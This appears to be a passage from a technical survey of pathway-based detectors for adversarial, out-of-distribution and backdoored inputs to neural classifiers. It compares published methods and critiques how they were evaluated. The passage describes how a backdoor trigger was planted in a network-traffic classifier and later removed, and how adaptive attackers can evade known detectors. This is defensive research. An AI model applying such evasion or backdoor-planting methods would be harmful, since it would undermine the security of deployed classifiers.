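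The input (0.7, 0.4), whose rank-2 similarity of 1 already misled the effective-path detector, causes a false alarm under either aim. Measures based on active neurons do no better. The input's hidden activations are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so it has the same sparsity as the attacked input, 0, and the same activation pattern, which matches neither class. Adding this input to the training data would stop the false alarm in a detector that stores activation patterns, but the detector would then miss the attack. If attacks are rare, ambiguous inputs like this one could account for nearly all the alarms.

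### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that warns when nothing in the training data supports a classification. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the classifier. For each correctly classified image, record the activation pattern of a late layer.
2. Store the patterns of each class separately.
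3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The enlarged set is the class's comfort zone.
4. For a new image, raise a warning if its pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the predicted class.

The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. In the example network, a normal B has the pattern 011. With γ = 0, the monitor flags both (0.7, 0.4) and the attacked input, whose pattern is 111. With γ = 1, B's comfort zone also includes 111, so the monitor flags neither.

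Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on ordinary images from the same source as the training data. On handwritten digits, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons. Their percentages fit a test set of 10,000 images, of which the classifier got 119 wrong, and imply the following counts:

| γ | Flagged | Flagged and misclassified | Flagged but correct | Misclassified but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
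| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

With γ = 0, nearly nine in ten images with unusual patterns were classified correctly, and 37 of the 119 misclassified images had a pattern the monitor had stored for the predicted class. With γ = 2, about a third of the flagged images were misclassified, 27 times the overall error rate, but the monitor missed 84% of the errors.

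For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in a late layer. With γ = 3, they report that 54.54% of the flagged images were misclassified. If the set contained 240 images, which fits the reported percentages, this would be six out of 11, too few for a reliable rate. Cheng and colleagues also stress that a warning is always genuine, because the pattern is outside the comfort zone. However, the network may still have classified the flagged image correctly.

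The monitor stores its patterns in binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of bit strings compactly but in practice can handle only about 200 neurons. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to convolutional layers to detect out-of-distribution images. The detector takes the highest activation in each channel and replaces it with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If four channels have maxima of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5, the pattern is 0101. The detector then finds the most similar training pattern and flags the image if the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, is too large. If the nearest stored pattern is 0111, the distance is 1.

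No single layer was best for every classifier, so the detector combines votes from several layers. Olber and colleagues choose the layers, the thresholds and how to summarise each channel using a validation set that contains out-of-distribution images. They report that the method outperformed existing detectors, but settings chosen using one kind of out-of-distribution image may not work well for another.

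On-off patterns don't record the size of an activation. The faulty-sensor input (0.2, 5.0) has the same pattern as a normal B, although its h3 is 19 and the normal B's is 3. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another kind of monitor, which uses the range of each neuron's values and would flag this input.

### Neuron activation coverage

A range records only the extremes. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, also take into account how often each value occurred in training. They first combine a neuron's activation with its influence to get its state:

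state = σ(a · ∂D/∂a).

Here a is the activation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal confidence in every class and the classifier's actual confidences. D grows as the classifier commits to one class. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The coverage of a state s is then

coverage = min(κ(s), r) / r,

where κ(s) is how densely the training inputs fill the region around s, and r is the density that counts as full coverage. With r = 2, a density of 0.5 gives a coverage of 0.25, and any density of 2 or more gives 1. The detector averages coverage over the neurons in a layer, adds up the layers, and flags inputs with a low total.

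A single odd training image adds a whole pattern to a comfort zone but hardly changes a density. However, the density method treats each neuron separately and pools all classes, so it can miss an unusual combination of neuron states that are each common.

Coverage doesn't resolve the false alarm in the example network. Before σ, the states of h1 and h3 are −0.06 and 0.25 for the input (0.7, 0.4), and −0.08 and 0.23 for the attacked input. They are 0.15 and 0 for the normal A input, and 0 and 2.98 for the normal B input. Both ambiguous inputs are far from the normal ones and close to each other.

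Liu, Tian and colleagues tested coverage on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four collections of foreign images. The table gives the AUCs, along with those of RMDS, a detector based on distances from class centres:

| Foreign images | Coverage, CIFAR-10 | Coverage, CIFAR-100 | RMDS, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
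| Textures | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Places | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

On CIFAR-100, coverage has the higher average (0.87 compared with 0.83) but does much worse on photographs of places. The best measure depends on the kind of image, even among out-of-distribution images.

### Interactions between neurons and weights

Coverage measures neurons but not the connections between them. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, study the product of each activation and the weight it passes through, Nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ·aⱼ. The effective path method ranks the same products to trace a path for each input, whereas Khaitan and Banerjee compare whole classes. They describe their framework as a diagnostic for classifiers, not a replacement for out-of-distribution detectors.

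Averaging the products over all images of a class and comparing the averages did not work. In InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, the average distance between classes fell from 2 × 10⁻⁹ before training to 6 × 10⁻¹³ afterwards, although the network had learned to tell the classes apart.

Counting how often each connection is "significant" gave a clearer result. A connection from neuron j to neuron i is significant for an image if

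|Nᵢⱼ| > n · Σₖ Nᵢₖ,

where n is the number of neurons that feed into i. The frequencies for one class form its profile, and the divergence between two profiles measures how far apart the classes are:

| Classifier | Before training | After training | After training, on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

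ImageNet-R contains cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The classes are much closer together on these images, which suggests that the network uses less distinctive connections to classify them. When Khaitan and Banerjee trained InceptionV3 on randomly shuffled labels, the distance between classes was only 0.012, so memorising the training images did not produce distinct profiles.

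The profiles are less useful for detecting a single foreign image. Khaitan and Banerjee found that the profiles of ImageNet-R classes were often close to those of the corresponding ordinary classes. A profile is also a frequency over many images, so it does not give a score for an individual image.

Under the significance rule, every connection into a neuron passes when the sum on the right-hand side is negative, but almost none pass when it is positive, because n is often in the hundreds or thousands. If the software follows the printed rule, the profiles mostly record how often each neuron's sum is negative, not which connections contributed to the prediction.

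### A search for revealing paths

Instead of deciding in advance which neurons matter, a detector can search for the ones that expose anomalies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, define a path as one neuron from each layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer. For each class, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random neuron in each layer.
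2. Take the activations of these neurons on the training images of the class, and fit a boundary around them.
3. Set a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, and measure the share of known anomalies that it rejects.
4. Replace the neuron in one randomly chosen layer and repeat steps 2 and 3. Keep the new neuron if the path now rejects more anomalies.
5. Stop after 5,000 replacements, then start again from another random path until there are 21.

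The boundary comes from a method called support vector domain description. It finds a centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/(ν·n)) · Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖zᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here zᵢ contains training image i's activations on the path, n is the number of images, and ξᵢ is how far image i may lie outside the sphere. A smaller ν penalizes such exceptions more heavily. Zhao and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which lets the boundary follow the data more closely than a plain sphere could.

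The detector scores a new image on each of the 21 paths for its predicted class. If the image looks normal on some paths and abnormal on others, the detector uses the median score from the larger group. Each path covers only a few neurons, an approach known as random subspaces, so an anomaly can show up on one path but not another. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of paths from one to three.

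Zhao and colleagues compared three detectors: effective-path similarity, their searched paths, and 21 paths drawn at random from the effective class path. The random paths also use one neuron per layer and a fitted boundary. The AUCs for a 44-layer CIFAR-10 classifier were:

| Abnormal input | Effective-path similarity | Random paths from the class path | Searched paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
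| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.976 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.854 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fooling images | 0.417 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The random paths do well on everything except Carlini–Wagner, and choosing them requires no examples of anomalies. Much of the improvement over effective-path similarity therefore comes from using activation values instead of overlap. The search helps most against Carlini–Wagner, the attack that changes the image least.

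Zhao and colleagues also compared the searched paths with existing detectors that do not use paths. They used mostly different detectors for attacks than for the other anomalies. On attacked images, the searched paths had the highest AUC in 11 of 25 combinations of attack and classifier. On the four out-of-distribution collections for each CIFAR-10 classifier, the searched paths had AUCs from 0.978 to 0.998.

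These results depend on knowing something about the anomalies in advance. The main search used examples of all the attacks in the test. When Zhao and colleagues selected paths using only FGSM, the detection rate for Carlini–Wagner on this classifier fell from 85% to 31% at a 5% false-alarm rate. They nonetheless write that the results generalise well beyond FGSM. The normal images for the search and the final thresholds also came from test data, which could make the published rates too high.

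In another experiment, they selected paths using out-of-distribution images and tested them on attacks, then did the reverse. Paths selected on attacks detected foreign and noisy images almost as well as specialised paths did. Transfer from out-of-distribution images to attacks was slightly worse in most cases and much worse in a few.

### Anomalies with confident predictions

Fooling images are meaningless pictures evolved until a classifier labels them with high confidence. Effective-path similarity scored between 0.42 and 0.54 on them across the five classifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 8.5% of the fooling images on the digit classifier, 3% on one house-number classifier and less than 0.2% on the other three.

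Zhao and colleagues explain that a confidently labelled anomaly has the same effective path as a normal input. The faulty-sensor input (0.2, 5.0) is an example. Its scores are 4.2 for A and 42.2 for B, and its path is x2 → h3 → B, as for a normal B. The runner-up path, x2 → h2 → A, is also the same, so the rank-1 similarity is 1 and the rank-2 similarity is 0. These are the most normal values possible on this measure, and the input differs from a normal B only in the size of its activations.

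In the results above, the detector identified the fooling images perfectly from random paths through the same class path once it used activation values. The neurons therefore carried the information needed for detection, but the similarity score discarded it.

Zhao and colleagues ran the effective-path method with another group's software. They describe the method as selecting neurons whose activations exceed a preset threshold, whereas Qiu and colleagues select a neuron's inputs until those inputs supply a chosen share of its value. The original version might score somewhat differently, but it also doesn't use the size of the activations once it has chosen the path.

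### Finding and removing a backdoor

A backdoor's trigger is already in the training data, so if developers build class paths or comfort zones from that data, the trigger's pathway becomes part of the reference for normal pathways.

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look instead for a group of inputs that the network handles differently from the rest. They use active paths, which are chains of connections from an input feature through active neurons to the output. A feature's contribution is its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In a ReLU network, this gradient adds up the effects of all active paths that start at the feature. The method groups inputs with similar contributions, then compares each group's average contributions with those of the largest group. An analyst examines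 the features that differ most.

Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a neural classifier that labels records of internet connections as benign or malicious. The classifier has 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. As the trigger, they used the time-to-live value, which limits how many steps a data packet can take through a network. The highest value in a normal record was between 62 and 64. They set the value to 66 in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious records in that 1% as benign. The classifier learned to label almost any record with a value of 66 as benign.

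The method found two groups among the records predicted as benign, and they differed most in their time-to-live value. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had a value of 66, compared with three of the 38,642 in the larger group.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers identified the active paths that the smaller group used more than 50 times. They then set the weights from the trigger feature into the first hidden layer to zero wherever those paths used them. This requires no retraining. In a second experiment, the trigger was a combination of the highest and lowest time-to-live values. The table gives the share of records that the network classified correctly:

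| Traffic | One feature: before | After | Two features: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, no trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Malicious, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Benign, no trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% | 99.57% | 99.71% |
| Benign, with trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% | 99.99% | 99.96% |

Removal reduced performance by at most 0.43 percentage points on traffic without the trigger. With the one-feature trigger, the error rate on benign traffic that carried the trigger rose from 0.02% to 1.10%. The reduction was probably small because time-to-live values are normally weak indicators of whether traffic is malicious. Cutting connections from a feature that is important for classification would likely reduce performance more.

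The method works only if the available data contains the trigger. It also cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so the analyst has to judge whether a feature's influence makes sense. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on one simulated dataset with backdoors they had planted, and did not compare it with other methods.

### Choosing a measure

None of these measures works for every kind of anomaly. The searched paths come closest, covering attacks, foreign images and noise, but Zhao and colleagues selected separate sets of paths for attacks and for the other anomalies. They did not test backdoors. Detecting a backdoor requires comparing groups of inputs, because the training data can no longer be used to define what is normal. A pathway detector also cannot flag an ordinary input that is misclassified but has a familiar pathway, as with the 37 misclassified digits whose patterns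 were already stored.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence functions, which measure the influence of trusted reference data rather than of neurons. The method varies the network's weights slightly and flags an input if the loss on that input does not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted data.

Combining several detectors would cover more kinds of anomaly but also raise more false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 1% of normal inputs would together flag almost 3%.

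## Whether an adversarial input must leave the normal pathway

Most pathway detectors for adversarial examples rest on the same argument, which has five premises:

1. A small pathway through the network can summarise a prediction.
2. Normal inputs of the same class share that pathway.
3. A small perturbation that changes the predicted class must recruit other neurons.
4. The resulting departure from the normal pathway is larger than the variation among normal inputs.
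5. An attacker who knows the measure cannot avoid the departure.

Gan and colleagues report observing that adversarial inputs tend to take distinctive paths. Ben Hmida and Khan hypothesize that attacks cause "systemic disruptions" in the flow of information, but neither paper offers a proof.

Experiments can show whether pathways are small, whether inputs of the same class share one, and whether attacked inputs depart from it more than normal inputs do. These results are empirical regularities, and those for attacked inputs hold only for the attacks tested. Showing that an attack must recruit other neurons, or that an informed attacker cannot avoid the departure, requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, and a single counterexample refutes either claim.

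### Small and shared pathways

The extraction rule produces an effective path for any prediction, so experiments have to show whether the path is small and whether the prediction depends on it. Gan and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of neurons were generally important in the networks they examined, even at θ = 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found that switching off parts of the effective path reduced accuracy. These results are good evidence that small pathways matter to the prediction, although Khakzar and colleagues showed that some pruning methods select neurons that were inactive on the original input.

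The evidence that inputs of the same class share a pathway is less direct. Gan and colleagues compared the class paths of different classes and found an average similarity of 28.8% in Inception-V4, 37.6% in ResNet-50 and 41.5% in VGG-16. No two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a similarity above 44%. This shows that paths differ between classes, but not how similar they are within a class.

A class path is the union of its members' paths, so those paths can all fit inside it without sharing any connections. Suppose two images of the same class each have a path of 200 connections, with none in common. Their union has 400 connections, and both images have a path similarity of 1. An attacked image whose path combined half of each would also score 1, although no normal image takes that route. Normal inputs tend to stay inside their class path, as the detection method requires, but the class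 path may also contain many routes that no normal input uses.

### Whether a change of class requires different neurons

An attack that changes the prediction must change some activations in the last hidden layer, because the network calculates the class scores from them. But the attack doesn't have to activate any new neurons. In the example network, moving the input from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.4) changes the prediction from A to B while all three hidden neurons stay active. h1 falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and h3 rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

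The effective path always changes when the prediction does, because it starts at the predicted class. However, a detector does not have the original input for comparison. It can only check whether the path is normal for the new class, so the argument needs a stronger claim. For a normal input x of class c, it requires

s(x′) ∉ N(c′) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and predicted class c′ ≠ c.

Here s(x′) is the summary of the altered input, such as its activation pattern or path similarity, and N(c′) is the set of summaries the detector accepts for class c′. The distance d measures the size of the perturbation.

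A summary maps many inputs to one value. The example network has infinitely many possible inputs but at most eight activation patterns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but the similarity of a path with 200 connections can take only 201 values. Very different inputs can therefore have the same summary, so a normal value does not guarantee that the input is normal.

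This does not prove that a successful attack exists either. An input with a normal summary helps the attacker only if it is also misclassified and close enough to the original. Whether such an input exists depends on the network, the summary and the size of the perturbation allowed.

We can answer the question for one input in the example network. Suppose a detector accepts only the normal activation patterns, with h1 and h2 active for class A, and h2 and h3 active for class B. On the normal A input (1.0, 0.2), x1 exceeds x2 by 0.8, and a perturbation of size ε can reduce this gap by at most 2ε. If ε is below 0.4, the gap stays positive, so h1 stays active and the pattern cannot match class B's. The detector therefore flags any such perturbation that causes a misclassification. At ε = 0.4, the input can become (0.6, 0.6), which the network assigns to B with a normal pattern.

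The claim fails at a much smaller ε when the summary is similarity to the predicted class's effective path. An FGSM step from the same input fools the classifier once ε exceeds 0.12, and the altered input immediately has the normal effective path of class B. The third premise is therefore not true of neural networks in general. It can be true of a particular input, summary and budget, but each case needs its own proof.

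### How large the departure is

Under fixed attacks, adversarial inputs often depart from the normal pathway enough to be detected. The AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the effective path and exceeded 0.99 for NeuroTrace on CIFAR-10. Gan and colleagues report 100% detection without false alarms on a DenseNet classifier, compared with 96% detection and 3.8% false alarms for Network Invariant Checking.

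But ordinary inputs can vary widely too. When Cheng and colleagues flagged every digit with an unfamiliar activation pattern, the classifier had labelled nearly nine in ten of the flagged digits correctly. The more the normal members of a class vary, the harder it is to satisfy both the second and the fourth premise.

A high detection rate is also an average, and an attacker may need only one success. If a detector misses 5% of altered images and the misses are independent, an attacker who submits 20 altered images has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

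### Attackers who know the measure

Detectors that perform well against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive attacks, as AmI did. Gan and colleagues tested their own detector, Ptolemy, against an adaptive attack, using AlexNet on ImageNet. They assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier, its inputs and the detector, and they set no limit on the perturbation.

Every attack fooled the classifier. The mean squared error between the original and altered images averaged 0.007 and never exceeded 0.035. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, these figures correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 21 and 48 brightness steps out of 255. This distortion is much larger than the change of roughly one step in the panda example, although Gan and colleagues describe it as low.

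Ptolemy still detected many of the altered images, but it did worse than against the fixed attacks. A weaker version of the attack, which accounted for only three of the network's eight layers, was easier to detect than the fixed attacks. Gan and colleagues plot the AUCs without stating the values in the text, and they give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for this test.

Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy can defend against adaptive attacks. Their result is better evidence than a test with fixed attacks alone, but it covers only one adaptive attack, which they call a best effort. That attack tried to meet a condition that was sufficient for evasion but not necessary, so a more direct attack might succeed more easily.

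They also report that detection did not depend strongly on how similar the original and target classes were, across path similarities from 0 to 0.34. That range is puzzling, because the average similarity they give for class paths in the same network is 36.2%, which is above the top of the range. Either they used a different measure, or they tested only pairs of classes less alike than average. In the second case, the test would have left out the pairs for which evasion is likely to be easiest.

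Ben Hmida and Khan did not test NeuroTrace against adaptive attacks, and they describe such a test as a crucial next step. They also caution against treating the results of the detector trained on all six attacks as evidence of how it would perform against a fully adaptive adversary.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Theory also gives reason to doubt that detection is an easy way around adversarial examples. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that one could use a robust detector for perturbations up to ε to build a robust classifier for perturbations up to ε/2.

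In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a normal input x if it gives x the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within distance ε. Rejecting x counts as an error, so a detector cannot be robust by rejecting everything.

The new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
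2. If it rejects the input, search for another input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, and that the detector is robust on x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ is also correct.

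The new classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector is not robust. If the detector fails on 10% of inputs at distance ε, the classifier fails on at most 10% at distance ε/2. The classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is no higher than the detector's.

In the example network, the detector based on activation patterns is robust at ε = 0.3 on the normal A input (1.0, 0.2), so the new classifier constructed from it must be correct for perturbations up to 0.15. An FGSM step of 0.15 moves this input to (0.85, 0.35), which the original network misclassifies as B. The detector rejects the perturbed input because all three hidden neurons are active. A search within 0.15 of it finds the original input, which the detector accepts as A. The search area contains no accepted B input, because h1 is active throughout it, so the new classifier correctly returns A.

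The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can detect or correct errors. A code that can detect some number of errors can correct about half as many, by choosing the valid message closest to the one received.

The search involves only two numbers in the example network but every pixel in a real one, where finding an accepted image nearby can be an intractable optimisation problem. The new classifier is therefore well defined but usually too slow to use.

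Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. It is also computationally inefficient, and it may reject normal inputs on which the classifier is not robust. If we ignore computing time, robust detection at one distance is therefore as hard as robust classification at half that distance.

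### Very high detection claims

The reduction makes it possible to compare a detector with the best robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. To do this, Tramèr converted published detection results into a lower bound on accuracy under attack:

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + R).

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and R is the classifier's error rate on normal inputs. The bound is conservative because it counts an input twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it.

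Tramèr applied this to 14 detectors, treating their results as if they held for every attack within the budget. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best one available for comparison at the time. The 14 include Network Invariant Checking and detectors that Lee, Miller, Roth and their colleagues published in 2018 and 2019:

| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
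|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Invariant Checking | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Network Invariant Checking | ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2 norm) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

When a detector's result is far above the best classifier's, the detector may have led to a breakthrough in robust classification that its developers did not notice, or its detection rate may not hold for all attacks. Tramèr considers the second explanation more likely and notes that most of the 14 detectors had no adaptive evaluation.

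The new classifier's inefficiency leaves some room for doubt, because a slow classifier might reach a level of robustness that no fast one can. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely with current techniques, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but accuracy is much lower on attacked images not used in training. The construction needs no additional training data, so it would have to overcome this limit through computation alone.

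The same calculation can be applied to NeuroTrace's results. The image classifier has an error rate of about 5%, and the detector trained on all six attacks missed at most 0.5% of the inputs from each attack and raised no false alarms. If these rates held for every perturbation up to 0.3, the accuracy with detection would be at least 94.5%. The reduction would then give a classifier with the same accuracy for perturbations up to 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 brightness steps. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 44% at 13 steps. Ben Hmida and Khan do not claim such an improvement, so their detection rates should be read as results for the six attacks, not for all perturbations up to 0.3.

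An adaptive test does not remove the problem if the attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues tested a 2021 detector against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier had a 5% error rate, and the detector missed up to 19% of attacks and raised up to 20% false alarms. Together these rates imply an accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier reached 10% accuracy at half the budget. On handwritten digits, their budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class. A perturbation of that size could often turn one digit into another, and no detector could reliably identify the result as an attack.

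Some defences come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy within a given budget, but the proven accuracies are far below the 90% or more that many detectors achieve against fixed attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues has 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector's accuracy is close to the classifier's at half the budget, which is consistent with the factor of two in the reduction.

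The reduction needs a pair of error rates, so it cannot convert results reported only as an AUC, which include most of those for the effective path and Ptolemy. It also does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of patch size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For instance, two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size.

### The defenders' replies

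Developers can reply that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it cannot stop them all. The example network supports this, since the detector based on activation patterns raises the smallest successful perturbation for the normal A input from just above 0.12 to 0.4, more than three times as large. However, the detector also rejects the genuine B input (0.7, 0.4).

For real networks, it is harder to show how much the detector makes attacks more difficult. Gan and colleagues argue that searching all possible perturbations for one that meets the exact path condition would take too much computation. Their limited search produced images that no longer resembled the originals. But the number of possible perturbations is just as large when attacking an undefended classifier, and FGSM needs only one step. Gan and colleagues leave more efficient searches to future work. A convincing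 estimate would compare the smallest successful perturbation with and without the detector, using the strongest attack available in each case.

Another reply is that few real attackers know the classifier's weights or the detector's rules, and this limited access does make an attack harder. NeuroTrace detected black-box attacks even when trained only on white-box ones. However, those black-box attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so the result does not show how well NeuroTrace would resist an attacker who has limited access but knows a detector is present. Such an attacker might also learn by observing which inputs the system rejects.

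Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the software is public. The Ptolemy release includes trained classifiers, class paths and the detection code, and Ben Hmida and Khan have released their code and graphs. An operator who relied on secrecy would need to train a separate classifier and keep its reference pathways private.

The third reply is to use the detector in audits after an incident. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend NeuroTrace for this and note that investigators can compare stored graphs from different events. False alarms are less of a problem when investigators examine only suspicious cases. If 5% of 1,000 disputed decisions involved attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 45 of the 50 attacks and raise about ten false alarms. Around 83% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with 0.9% when one input in 10,000 is an attack.

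An audit cannot undo the original decision, and an attacker who expects one can still try to evade a known detector. But investigators can choose a new detector later, when the attacker can no longer change the input. They do not need to store a graph for every input, because they can recreate each graph from the saved image and the classifier's weights. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up about 3 KB, roughly 1,700 times less than its 5.3 MB graph.
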